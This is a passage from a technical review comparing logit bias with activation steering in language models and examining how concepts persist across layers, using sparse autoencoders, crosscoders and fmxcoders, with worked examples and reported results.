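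These methods avoid several limits of a fixed bias. A classifier for cookware can penalize "saucepan" as well as "pot", and it can use context to tell a card game from a river. The methods require a second model, which someone has to train and then run at every step. Logit bias can therefore take context into account, and comparing steering with a fixed list of words tests it against the weakest form of logit bias.

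### SWAI: word counts in place of a second model

An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, tried to keep the sensitivity to context without the second model. Their method, SWAI, starts by counting tokens in labelled text, such as news articles rewritten for elementary, intermediate and advanced readers. For a target class r, let c_r be the number of times a token appears in that class, c_o the number of times it appears in the other classes, and N_r and N_o the total numbers of tokens. Leaving out a small smoothing term that keeps rare tokens from producing extreme values, the score is

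s = log[c_r / (N_r − c_r)] − log[c_o / (N_o − c_o)]

and dividing by its estimated error gives

score = s / √(1/c_r + 1/c_o)

Suppose a token appears 90 times in 100,000 tokens of elementary text and 30 times in 100,000 tokens of the rest. Then s is 1.1 and the final score is 5.2. A token with counts of 3 and 1 has the same s, but its final score is only about 0.95, because a difference between such small counts could easily be due to chance.

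At each generation step, SWAI takes the 100 most likely tokens, ranks them by score, and adds 1.5 to the logits of the top half. If that half held 50 per cent of the probability before, it now holds 82 per cent. The scores are fixed, but a token gets the bias only when it is already among the 100 most likely, which removes most of the pressure to put words where they don't fit. The full stop has the second-highest score for elementary text, so the bias presumably shortens sentences as well as changing vocabulary.

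An and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the output matched its target, with three possible classes in each task. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | Reading level, Llama 3.1 8B | Reading level, Llama 3.2 1B | Politeness, Llama 3.1 8B | Politeness, Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 49.5 |
| GeDi | 39.0 | 37.7 | 22.1 | 15.6 |
| DExperts | 35.1 | 15.6 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
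| SWAI | 84.5 | 71.1 | 77.2 | 79.2 |

SWAI's lead on reading level was large, but the baselines were weak. Both Llamas were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, so it is unsurprising that prompting scored close to chance. DExperts' agreement with the target level was exactly zero after correcting for chance, which is what happens if the judge gives every text the same label. On toxicity, where DExperts did work, SWAI's lead was small (78.3 against 76.9 per cent), and DExperts had the better F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Three human raters recognised the intended reading level less often than GPT-4o did, in 78 per cent of elementary texts, 63 per cent of intermediate ones and 73 per cent of advanced ones.

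There is better evidence that the effect comes from the scores themselves. Shuffling them among the tokens lowered reading-level accuracy by 28 to 46 points. Using the advanced table when the target was elementary lowered accuracy on the elementary class from 91.7 to 9.5 per cent.

Accuracy depends heavily on the size of the bias. On reading level with the 8B model, it was 64.7 per cent at a bias of 1.0, peaked at 84.5 at 1.5, and fell again at 2.0 and 2.5. The main result is also 84.5 per cent, so An and colleagues seem to have chosen the bias on the same test they report. They did not compare SWAI with activation steering in the main text or the appendices.

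### What access each method needs

One argument for SWAI is that it never touches the model's internal activations. However, it needs more than the fixed list of logit biases that a commercial API accepts, because the tokens it favours change at every step.

| Method | Access to the main model | Extra work at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed logit bias | A setting in the API | One addition per listed token |
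| GeDi, FUDGE, DExperts | Logits at every step, before sampling | Running one or two other models |
| SWAI | Logits at every step, before sampling | Looking up 100 scores |
| Activation steering | Activations at a chosen layer | Adding one vector |

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, noted that APIs generally don't expose the activations that steering needs. In practice, this limits steering to people using open models and companies running closed ones. Anyone with that access can also change the logits, so only they can choose between steering and logit bias.

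### Tests of both methods on one task

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare logit bias and steering most directly in *SEAL*. They wanted reasoning models to spend less time checking their work and switching approaches, which often wastes thousands of tokens. The logit-bias version lowered the logits of words such as "wait" and "alternatively", usually by 3. The steering version added a difference-of-means vector at each paragraph break, pointing from steps that check or switch towards steps that carry on with the solution.

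The experiments covered three models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. Steering was more accurate than the penalty in 12 of 15 comparisons, equally accurate in one and less accurate in two, with the penalty using the best of three word lists each time. Most of the gaps were small. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.8 per cent unaided, 88.2 with the best penalty and 89.4 with steering, so steering beat the penalty by six questions. The largest gap was on programming, where the same model scored 46.3 per cent with the best penalty and 51.7 with steering.

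The models' text is more informative than their scores. With "wait" and "alternatively" suppressed, the models did more checking and switching using other phrases, such as "let me double-check". Steering reduced these reworded steps as well, which is good evidence that the vector acts on something broader than a couple of words. However, the penalty was fixed, and a classifier that recognised checking in any wording might have caught the paraphrases too.

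Turner and colleagues compared steering with context-dependent methods, and steering had no clear advantage. It turned positive film reviews negative 43 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for FUDGE, and negative reviews positive 56 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for FUDGE. Steered text was less toxic, with an average score of 0.112 against FUDGE's 0.128. But they took most of the other methods' results from earlier papers, which used different sampling settings, and FUDGE's toxicity score came from a much smaller model, GPT-2 Medium. There still seems to be no fair test of steering against a modern context-dependent bias such as SWAI.

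Steering can also make a model include or exclude a given word, as logit bias is usually used to do. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) reports success at both. The researchers first tried to exclude a word by adding a vector made from prompts that told the model to avoid it. This failed. When they multiplied the vector by the unembedding matrix, the forbidden word had one of the highest logits, presumably because an instruction to avoid a word also mentions it. They then excluded the word successfully by subtracting the vector for including it.

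*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) suppresses a concept by combining a negative steering vector with a subtraction at the logits. The paper's model has a built-in layer of labelled concepts, so the researchers can calculate how much each concept adds to each token's logit. They subtract only the positive contributions, because subtracting the negative ones would raise the logits of tokens that the concept had made less likely, promoting unintended words.

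A steering vector might just be an indirect way of changing a few logits. At the last layer it nearly is, and *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that a vector trained there works differently from those trained at earlier layers. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that looks very similar at earlier layers. The vector was the difference between the mean activations for hard and easy mathematics questions. Adding it made models reason for longer, and subtracting it made them stop sooner, with smooth changes in between. Its main effect on the output was on the logit of a single token, the one that ends the reasoning, which fell when the vector was added and rose when it was subtracted.

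Sheng and colleagues changed the marker's logit directly to find out whether it was all that mattered. A 7-billion-parameter model normally reasoned for about 3,400 tokens and scored 92 per cent on MATH-500. When they doubled the logit, the model reasoned for about 1,000 tokens, then wrote answers averaging 5,800 tokens, and its score fell to 56 per cent. When they multiplied the logit by 0.8, it reasoned for over 11,000 tokens and got nothing right. They conclude that the logit changes as a result of the model's planning and does not cause it.

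That may be true, but the test is poor because multiplying a logit is very different from adding a bias to it. Doubling a logit of 20 adds 20, which almost guarantees that the token is chosen, while doubling a logit of −5 makes the token *less* likely. A small added bias, adjusted as finely as the steering strength, might have shortened the reasoning just as smoothly.

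## What the mathematics says about where the two methods agree and differ

A steering vector added after the last layer is almost the same thing as a logit bias. Leave out the final normalisation for a moment, so that z = W_U · h_L. Then

W_U(h_L + αv) = W_U h_L + αW_U v

and steering adds b = αW_U v to the logits. Each token's bias is α times the dot product of v with that token's row of the unembedding matrix. Nothing in b depends on the text, so this is a fixed bias with the usual faults of one.

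### What the final normalisation changes

The most common kind of normalisation uses the root-mean-square size, r = ‖h_L‖/√d, where d is the number of entries in the activation. Write G for the diagonal matrix of the learned constants in this step and r' for the size after steering. The steered logits are

z' = (r/r') z + (α/r') W_U G v

The first term is the original logits multiplied by a single number, which has the same effect as changing the sampling temperature. If αv is at right angles to the activation and half as long, r' is 1.12 times r, and a gap of 5 between two logits shrinks to about 4.5 before the bias is added. The second term is a bias with a fixed pattern across tokens, but its size depends on the activation's length. Adding the vector after the normalisation would avoid both complications.

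Normalisation also limits how large any logit can be, because the dot product of a row of W_U with a vector of fixed length is bounded, whereas a logit bias can be as large as you like. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, show that normalisation puts all activations on a sphere, which the unembedding matrix stretches and rotates into an ellipsoid in a lower-dimensional subspace of the logit space. They measured how far outputs from four open models lay from each model's ellipsoid, and the closest ellipsoid always belonged to the model that had produced the output, by several orders of magnitude. Steering before the normalisation leaves the logits on the ellipsoid, whereas a bias on a single token should nearly always take them off it.

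### Why most logit biases have no matching steering vector

The unembedding matrix has only d columns, so its rank is at most d. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) use this to prove that a model's logits lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions. In one of their examples, the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and d is 4,096. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a logit bias can change them in 99,999 independent ways. Steering can change them in at most 4,096 independent ways. Using only the API's outputs, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that d is about 4,096 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

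It also holds for steering at any layer, since every steered activation goes through the same matrix at the end.

A model with two dimensions, three tokens and no normalisation illustrates the limit. Its rows are A = (2,0), B = (0,2) and C = (1,1). If the final activation is (1,0), the logits for A, B and C are 2, 0 and 1. The table gives the resulting probabilities and those after three interventions, all in per cent.

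| Intervention | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 9.0 | 24.5 |
| Add (0,1) to the activation | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Add 2 to B's logit | 42.2 | 42.2 | 15.5 |
| Add (0,1.26) to the activation | 25.2 | 42.2 | 32.6 |

Adding (0,1) raises B's logit by 2, as the logit bias does, but it also raises C's by 1. C's row is halfway between A's and B's, so for any activation C's logit is the average of theirs. The logit bias makes A's and B's logits both 2 and leaves C's at 1, so no activation can produce the same logits. A longer vector gives B the same probability as the logit bias does, 42.2 per cent, but it also raises C's probability, which the logit bias lowers.

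In a real model, the limit probably matters less than the number of dimensions suggests. Perhaps fifty tokens have an appreciable probability at a given position. If their rows are linearly independent, some vector of 4,096 numbers can produce any pattern of biases on those fifty. The vector also shifts each of the other 99,950 logits by the dot product of that token's row with the vector. Those shifts are harmless at this position but may not be at the next, so the limit matters most for a bias that has to work at every position.

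### Which vector changes a concept at the output

Token C moved because its row overlaps with B's. Park, Choe and Veitch worked out which vector avoids such side effects for concepts in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". If the concept has a direction u in the unembedding matrix, the "queen" row minus the "king" row and the "woman" row minus the "man" row both point along u. This direction measures the concept because, given that the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "king") are proportional to u · h_L.

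The vector to add is usually a different one. It has to satisfy

v · u > 0, and v · u' = 0 for the direction u' of every concept that can vary independently

Suppose u = (1,0) stands for male to female and u' = (1,1) for small to capital letters. Adding u raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it raises "King" over "king" by 1 as well. Adding (1,−1) does only the first. The paper's recipe for finding such a vector in a real model is

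v = C⁻¹u

where C is the covariance matrix of the rows of W_U across the vocabulary. It rests on an assumption that knowing one concept's value for a random word (whether it is French, say) reveals little about another's (whether it refers to a woman). Even then the proof leaves some freedom in the choice of matrix, which they settle by convenience. Lee and colleagues see the main contribution as tying together three meanings of "linear representation": a concept is a direction, a linear classifier can measure it, and a steering vector can change it.

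On Llama 2, with prompts such as "Long live the", adding the male-to-female vector raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" and barely changed that of "King" relative to "king". At the highest strength, "queen" ranked first and "king" had dropped out of the top five. The same paper reports that 26 of 27 concepts had a consistent direction, and that the directions of unrelated concepts were nearly at right angles once C was taken into account. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this kind of orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. If so, the angles are weak evidence, and the steering result is stronger evidence.

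There is a further problem, which a follow-up from the same group takes on. A constant ratio between "King" and "king" doesn't stop both from losing probability to some third word. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, show this on Gemma-3-4B with a sentence that ends "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Steering from plain verbs to third-person ones ought to move probability from "maintain" to "maintains". Along the way, plain addition gave a good deal of it to "to". Their remedy is to move in small steps Δ, each solving

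C_h Δ = εu

where ε sets the size of the step. C_h is again a covariance matrix of the rows of W_U, but it weights each token by its current probability, so the direction of the step depends on the context and changes as the steering proceeds. They prove that this disturbs everything else as little as possible, if u measures the concept perfectly and the concept separates cleanly from the rest of the distribution. In their tests it preserved the unrelated probabilities better than addition did. Plain addition often came close when the vector was a difference of means, though it could still reorder the unrelated tokens. So even at the last layer, where steering is nearly a fixed logit bias, a fixed vector isn't the ideal one. Both papers leave the middle layers to future work.

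### Why a target token can rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove what happens as the strength grows, in a model simple enough to solve. It has no normalisation and no layers above the steered one. Each token belongs to exactly one concept, and the model has learned its training data perfectly. Steering with a difference of means then makes the probability of token t proportional to

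p(t) · exp(αM(t))

where M(t) is the average log-probability of t in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it. This is a logit bias of αM(t), and one could work out M from output probabilities without ever looking at an activation. It is a close relative of the token scores in SWAI, which compare how common a word is in target text and in other text. In this idealised setting, averaging activations and counting words come to nearly the same thing.

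Tokens of the target concept all have a positive M, and the rest have zero or less. One might expect every target token to keep gaining, but the slope is

dp(t)/dα = p(t) · [M(t) − M̄]

where M̄ is the average of M under the model's current probabilities. A token gains only while it is above that average. Steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M, so the average climbs and eventually passes every token except those with the highest M. Suppose the concept is bridges, with M = 3 for "bridge", 1.5 for "river" and 0 for everything else. The probabilities in per cent are:

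| Strength | "bridge" | "river" | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 90 |
| 1 | 13 | 27 | 60 |
| 1.5 | 34 | 32 | 34 |
| 2 | 60 | 27 | 13 |
| 3 | 90 | 9 | 1 |

The probability of "river" more than triples and then returns to its starting value, even though its bias grows throughout. The softmax alone produces this pattern, so a rise and fall in probability isn't evidence that steering did something a logit bias couldn't.

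The total probability of the target concept only increases as the steering strength grows, roughly along an S-shaped curve. Off-target tokens that rise at all peak at lower strengths than target tokens, which leaves a range of strengths where the concept is prominent and the model still has several words to choose from. For small strengths, the theory also predicts that the loss on ordinary text grows with the square of the strength, so halving the strength cuts the increase to a quarter. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily makes the model worse overall. This follows fairly directly from the assumption of perfect training, since any change to a perfect predictor makes its predictions worse.

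We can prove less about a real transformer, but we can work out what happens when steering is very strong. Each later layer normalises its input, which limits how much it can add in response to a large vector. As α grows, αv therefore becomes much larger than everything else in the residual stream, and the logits approach W_U · Norm(v), which is the logit lens applied to the steering vector. In this limit, the next-word probabilities no longer depend on the prompt.

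They tested eleven models, from a one-layer GPT to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen, on twelve concepts. The rise and fall appeared across models and concepts. At a strength of 200, steering towards evil favoured words such as "horrifying" and "murderous", and steering towards mathematics favoured "algebra". When the vector was added at the final layer, the winning tokens were generally those with the highest M. This was not true at middle layers, as one would expect if the simple theory holds only at the final layer. The concept's frequency in generated text mostly followed the S-shape. They traced a dip in one curve for evil to the judge, another language model, which had been counting words like "cold" and "sad" as evil.

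### One layer earlier

A single neuron is enough to break the equivalence. Take the three tokens from before and put one sublayer between the steering vector and the output. It has one neuron, which adds

(0,2) · max(0, h_1 + h_2 − 1.5)

to the activation h = (h_1, h_2). In a context where h = (1,0), the neuron's input is −0.5 and it stays off. Adding (0,1) raises the input to 0.5, so the neuron switches on and contributes another (0,1), and the final activation moves by (0,2). In a context where h = (−1,0), the same vector raises the input from −2.5 to −1.5. The neuron stays off and the final activation moves by only (0,1).

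The logits of A, B and C therefore change by 0, 4 and 2 in one context and by 0, 2 and 1 in the other. The odds of B against A increase 55-fold in the first context and about 7-fold in the second, whereas a fixed logit bias would multiply them by the same factor in both. The effect of steering is also no longer proportional to its strength. In the context (1,0), doubling the strength from 0.5 to 1 quadruples the change in the final activation, from 0.5 to 2.

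For a small enough push there is still a formula. Leaving out the final normalisation again,

z' − z ≈ αW_U J(x) v

where J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the rate at which each entry of the final activation changes with each entry of the earlier one. It depends on the text x, and the Jacobian lens replaces it with an average over many texts. In the context (1,0) the neuron is off, so J is the identity matrix and the formula predicts a shift of (0,1), half the true one. Steering vectors are often large enough for this to be a real worry.

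Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, rewrote a full-sized model's whole computation on one text as a linear one, with a matrix for each input token. He froze the nonlinear parts, such as the attention weights, at the values they take on that text. The result matched the model's own output with a relative error of about one in a million, but the matrices hold only for that exact sequence. They differ from the J(x) in the formula above, which also includes how the frozen parts would respond to a change. Still, their dependence on the text makes it hard to believe that a single table could turn middle-layer vectors into logit biases.

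### How steering reaches later tokens

So far the steered position has been the one that produces the next word. Attention gives a middle-layer vector a second route. At every position, each head multiplies the normalised activation by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. A later position t gives an earlier position s a weight proportional to

exp(q_t · k_s / √d_k)

where q_t is the query at t, k_s is the key at s and d_k is their length. It then takes in the value from s in proportion to that weight. Steering position s at a middle layer changes its keys and values in the layers above. Later positions may attend to s more or less than they would have, and they receive something different when they do. If a head gave s a weight of 0.3 and happened to copy v unchanged, the later position would receive 0.3v without anyone having added a vector there. The model keeps these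 keys and values as it writes, so the change lasts as long as s remains in the context.

A change after the last layer cannot affect later positions through attention, because no attention head reads the final activation. It changes the logits at one position and affects later text only through the token the model outputs.

In the earlier example, "On Sunday they walked down to the", suppose someone tries to make the model mention a bridge by intervening only at the final "the", but the model picks "water". With a logit bias, the probabilities for the following word are exactly what they would be if an untouched model had written "water". With middle-layer steering, later positions can still attend to the altered keys and values at "the", so a bridge may stay more likely for the rest of the sentence. When people steer at every generated position, the vector affects later positions both directly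 and through attention, and we can't tell from the text alone which route mattered.

In principle, a logit bias that changes at every step can reproduce the output of steering exactly. At each step, one could run the model with and without the vector on the same text, take the difference z' − z, and add it to the unsteered logits. But finding this bias requires running the steered model or training something else to predict what it would do. The practical comparison is therefore between steering and the biases people can find with little computation.

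### The log-odds of a concept and the logits of tokens

A change that varies from token to token and from context to context can still be simple when measured on the concept. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that a model acts as if it assigned a probability to a concept, such as having a psychopathic persona. Examples in the prompt supply evidence for the concept, while steering changes the prior, the probability before any evidence. With N examples in the prompt and steering strength α,

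log-odds of the concept = aα + b + gN^k

where a, b, g and k are constants fitted to the model's behaviour and k is below 1, so that each new example counts for a little less. The term aα comes from assuming that a linear classifier along the concept direction reads off the model's belief. Adding αv then moves the classifier's output by a fixed amount per unit of strength, whatever the prompt.

Their main experiments asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say a given statement, with "Yes" or "No" as the answer. The persona would answer "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, which separates the concept from the tokens. Suppose the model gives the persona's answer 20 per cent of the time on both halves. Raising the concept's log-odds by 2 lifts that to 65 per cent on both. Adding 2 to the logit of "Yes" lifts it to 65 per cent on the "Yes" half but cuts it to 3 per cent on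 the "No" half. A steering vector that works on the whole set has to push "Yes" up for some statements and down for others, which a fixed bias on the two answers can't do.

At steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average behaviour across five personas. The formula also predicts how many examples steering can replace, since the persona's behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero. If b were −6, g were 1 and k were 0.5, an unsteered model would need 36 examples to reach that point. Steering that added 2 to the log-odds would cut this to 16. For the real personas, the predicted crossing points had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured ones.

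It is less clear how much this shows about the inside of the model. The derivation assumes linearity, so only the fit can support that assumption, and an S-shaped curve with four free constants can fit many patterns of data. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over many questions, which could hide large differences between individual questions. The straight line held for strengths between −3 and 3 on three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two, but broke down outside those ranges. Steering typically worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on one small model, Phi-4-mini.

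## What measurements show about one concept across many layers

Bigelow and colleagues could steer effectively at only one or a few layers, though the concept may also have been present at others. Researchers can often detect the same concept at many layers of a model, and when they say that it "spans" those layers, they may mean different things. One layer may write the concept, after which the residual stream carries it unchanged to later layers. The concept may be present at many layers while its direction changes from one to the next. Or several layers may each write part of it.

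Suppose the part of the activation that represents a bridge has only two numbers. After each of four layers, it might be:

| | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried | (4,0) | (4,0) | (4,0) | (4,0) |
| Turning | (4,0) | (3.5,2) | (2,3.5) | (0,4) |
| Jointly written | (1,0) | (2,0) | (3,0) | (4,0) |

A classifier trained separately at each layer would detect the bridge at all four layers in every row, so its results don't distinguish the rows. The cosine between the directions at layers 10 and 13 identifies the turning concept, because it is 0 for that concept and 1 for the other two. Those two differ in length, which stays at 4 for the carried concept and grows for the jointly written one.

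The growing row could mean that each layer independently detects that the text is about a bridge, or that only layer 10 detects it and later layers amplify the signal. Only an intervention, such as deleting layer 10's contribution, can distinguish the two. The total would be (3,0) if the other layers work independently, because they would still add their parts, but the bridge signal would disappear if they only amplify. A real concept could also pass unchanged through some layers, change direction at others and gain strength along the way.

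### Early evidence that coordinates shift

The tuned lens was early evidence of turning. It could read predictions from early layers of GPT-Neo that the logit lens could not. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, give the formula for its translation at layer l:

h' = h + W_l h + b_l

Training adjusts the matrix W_l and the vector b_l so that the translated activation, once turned into token probabilities, comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction. If both are zero, the result is the ordinary logit lens. Training also penalises large weights, so the translation departs from the logit lens only where that improves the predictions. It departs a lot at early layers, which suggests that directions there differ from those the output uses.

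However, the translation can learn more than a change of coordinates. If an early layer holds only the current word, "Barack", the tuned lens can learn to map that direction to a high logit for "Obama", because "Obama" so often follows "Barack", even though the model may not have predicted anything yet. In that case no direction has turned, and the lens has only learned which concept tends to come after which. The tuned lens is therefore good evidence that the logit lens misses information, but rather weak evidence about how far any one concept's direction turns.

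Lawson and colleagues also compared whole activations at neighbouring layers, after subtracting each layer's mean. The activations were fairly similar, and more so in larger models. A single layer therefore changes the residual stream only a little, but small changes can add up. If a direction turned 5 degrees the same way at each layer, it would be at a right angle to its original direction after 18 layers.

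### One dictionary for all layers

Sparse autoencoders trained separately at layers 10 and 11 have different dictionaries, without any indication of which entry in one matches the bridge entry in the other. Lawson and colleagues avoided this problem with a multi-layer sparse autoencoder, which learns a single dictionary from the activations of every layer. Each layer's activation is a separate training example, and an entry has the same direction at every layer where it is active. If the residual stream carries concepts unchanged, an entry should become active at some layer and stay active at later ones.

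Across 10 million tokens, most entries were active at several layers, but on any one token an entry was usually active at only one. For example, the bridge entry might be active at layer 8 in a text that names the bridge and at layer 16 in a text that only describes it, perhaps because the model needs more layers to identify the bridge from a description.

The researchers treated an entry's activity as a distribution over layer numbers and computed its variance. For a typical entry, the variance over all tokens was 54 to 88 per cent of the variance for all entries together, so most entries were active across a wide range of layers. The variance within a single token was about 1 to 10 per cent of that entry's variance over all tokens. In a 24-layer model with total activity spread evenly over the layers, these ratios would give a standard deviation of 5 to 6.5 layers across tokens and 0.5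 to 2 layers within one token.

This result could count against carrying, but turning would also produce it, because a concept that turns away from one entry's direction will activate another entry. To test whether a general shift in coordinates was responsible, the researchers first passed the activations through the tuned lens's translations. If it was, entries should have stayed active for longer. They did, but only modestly, and the variance across tokens fell to between 37 and 41 per cent of the total. The general shift therefore seems to explain rather little. The test could still have missed turns particular to one concept, because the tuned lens has only one translation per layer.

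The method may also make concepts carried across layers look local. The main dictionaries keep only the 32 most active entries for each activation, and activations grow longer with depth. A bridge vector that stays at length 4 therefore makes up a shrinking share of the stream, and its entry can drop out of the top 32 while the vector is still there. Some concepts may also really disappear. Lawson and colleagues point out that early layers probably encode mostly the current token, while later layers encode more about the surrounding text.

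### How a crosscoder follows a concept

A multi-layer sparse autoencoder represents a concept with the same direction at every layer. The crosscoder that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) instead groups directions at different layers into one concept if they are active on the same text, so a concept's direction can change from layer to layer.

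The crosscoder first reads the activations from all layers and computes a single shared code:

f = ReLU(Σ_l E_l h_l + b)

E_l is the encoder, a matrix that reads layer l, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The code f has one number per dictionary entry, so the bridge entry has a single activity for the whole stack. Each layer then has its own decoder, D_l, which rebuilds that layer's activation from the shared code:

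ĥ_l = D_l f + b_l

Column j of D_l is w_(j,l), the direction of entry j at layer l. Its length is called the decoder norm. Training minimises

Σ_l ‖h_l − ĥ_l‖² + Σ_j f_j Σ_l ‖w_(j,l)‖

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second keeps the code sparse by penalizing each active entry according to the sum of its decoder norms across the layers.

Suppose the bridge entry has an activity of 4 and its directions at two layers are (1,0) and (0.6,0.8). It contributes (4,0) to the first layer and (2.4,3.2) to the second, so a single entry represents the concept at both layers even though its direction turns by 53 degrees. The sparsity penalty is 4 × (1 + 1) = 8. Lindsey and colleagues considered basing the penalty on the combined length of the two directions instead, which would make it about 5.7. But that would lower the penalty for entries that spread over several layers,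 so large decoder norms at many layers would be weaker evidence that the concept is present at all of them.

### What the 2024 crosscoders found

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate sparse autoencoders. With the same total number of entries, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. This is good evidence that the layers share a lot of structure, since one crosscoder entry could replace several entries in the separate autoencoders. In large training runs, however, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss.

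Lindsey and colleagues then looked at 50 random entries. Most had their largest decoder norm at one layer and smaller norms before and after it. The norm sometimes dropped suddenly but often declined gradually, and many entries had substantial norms at most or even all layers. An entry's directions at different layers were much more similar than expected by chance, but they still drifted a lot, even between layers where the norm stayed large. The amount of drift varied widely between entries. Some kept a fairly stable direction wherever they were present, while one persisted through the whole model with a rapidly changing direction. They conclude that the residual stream does not just passively carry these concepts.

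The decline in decoder norm at later layers could result from how the activations were rescaled before training, which made every layer count about equally. If the model's residual stream grew with depth, as it does in the models that Lawson and colleagues measured, the decoder norm would shrink even for a vector carried unchanged from layer to layer.

A second experiment suggests how a concept's direction changes between layers. The researchers trained a crosscoder to read the residual stream just before an MLP and reconstruct both that activation and the MLP's output. Its entries fell into three clear groups: those that appeared only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. In the last group, each entry's two directions were positively but only weakly correlated on average. The MLP seems to read many concepts along one direction and write them back along another, otherwise unchanged.

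Each layer adds to the stream, so writing a concept along a new direction doesn't remove its component along the old one. If the bridge is (4,0) and the MLP adds (0,2), the stream holds (4,2). The bridge has turned by 27 degrees, but a later layer that reads along the original direction still gets 4. In the turning row of the first table, the bridge ends at (0,4), so the layers must also have removed the original component. A crosscoder would show drift in both cases, but only in the second would a later layer reading along the original direction get 0.

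### Joint formation or later amplification

Many decoder norms also grow gradually before they peak. This may be due to cross-layer superposition, in which a concept has no neuron of its own and is spread over neurons in several layers. In ordinary superposition, those neurons are all in one layer.

Consecutive layers can share one job because each layer usually makes only a small change to the stream, so two neighbouring layers read almost the same input and work nearly in parallel. If recognising a bridge takes three steps and the model has 18 layers, each step can be spread over several layers. For example, some neurons at layer 6 could detect the bridge from words such as "river" and "span", while others at layer 7 detect it from its name, and both groups could add to the same concept.

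The other reading is that one layer produces the concept and the next amplifies it. Lindsey and colleagues say either reading is possible and that choosing between them would require analysing the circuits involved. Decoder norms can't show which is right, because they describe the total in the stream and not how each layer came to add its share.

### A challenge to the crosscoder evidence

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, argue that standard crosscoders mostly fail to find concepts that span layers. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models: GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B. They then calculated two scores for each entry. The first, norm coherence, uses the decoder norms N_l:

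norm coherence = Σ_l N_l / max_l N_l

The score is 1 if the entry has a nonzero decoder norm at only one layer, and 8 if all eight norms are equal. The second score, functional coherence, uses the same formula with S_l in place of N_l. S_l is the average relative change in the entry's activity when the crosscoder receives zeros in place of the activation from layer l. Suppose zeroing layer 3 changes the bridge entry's activity by 80 per cent and zeroing any other layer changes it by 10 per cent. The functional coherence is then (0.8 + 7 × 0.1) / 0.8, or about 1.9, so the entry depends mainly on layer 3.

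The standard crosscoders had an average norm coherence above 7 and an average functional coherence of only about 2. Their decoder norms were spread almost evenly across the layers, yet one or two layers determined whether a typical entry was active.

This is a problem for anyone who reads large decoder norms as a sign of joint writing. But functional coherence measures how the crosscoder reads the language model, which the test leaves unchanged. If the stream carries a bridge vector through all eight layers, the encoder can read it from any one of them and gains little from using the other seven. A concept that is present in every layer can therefore have a functional coherence of 1. One of the paper's examples is an entry that detects digits, with a functional coherence of 1.0 and a norm coherence of 5.8. The token is still a digit at the next layer, so it would be surprising if the other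 layers held no trace of it.

The training also differed from that in the 2024 study. Demou and colleagues limited the number of active entries directly and didn't penalize decoder norms, so nothing discouraged an entry from having large norms at every layer. Lindsey and colleagues penalized decoder norms and found that they typically peaked at one layer. Their evidence that concepts are present at many layers is therefore somewhat stronger than the new result suggests, though it still doesn't show joint writing.

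### What fmxcoders change

Demou and colleagues' fmxcoder changes the standard crosscoder in two ways. First, it builds an entry's weights for all layers from a smaller set of shared numbers (low-rank tensor factorization), so adjusting the weights at one layer also affects those at the others. In a standard crosscoder, an entry's weights at different layers are not linked. Second, during training, each layer has a 5 per cent chance of being replaced by zeros in the input for each token, but the fmxcoder must still rebuild all eight layers. At least one layer is missing for about a third of tokens, so an entry that depends on a single layer will sometimes fail.

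On Pythia-410M, only the combination of the two changes raised functional coherence, roughly doubling it. The researchers also tested how well individual entries could sort texts in six classification tasks, such as identifying a programming language or the sentiment of a review. The average F1 scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | Separate sparse autoencoders | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder, no hidden layers | fmxcoder, hidden layers |
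|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

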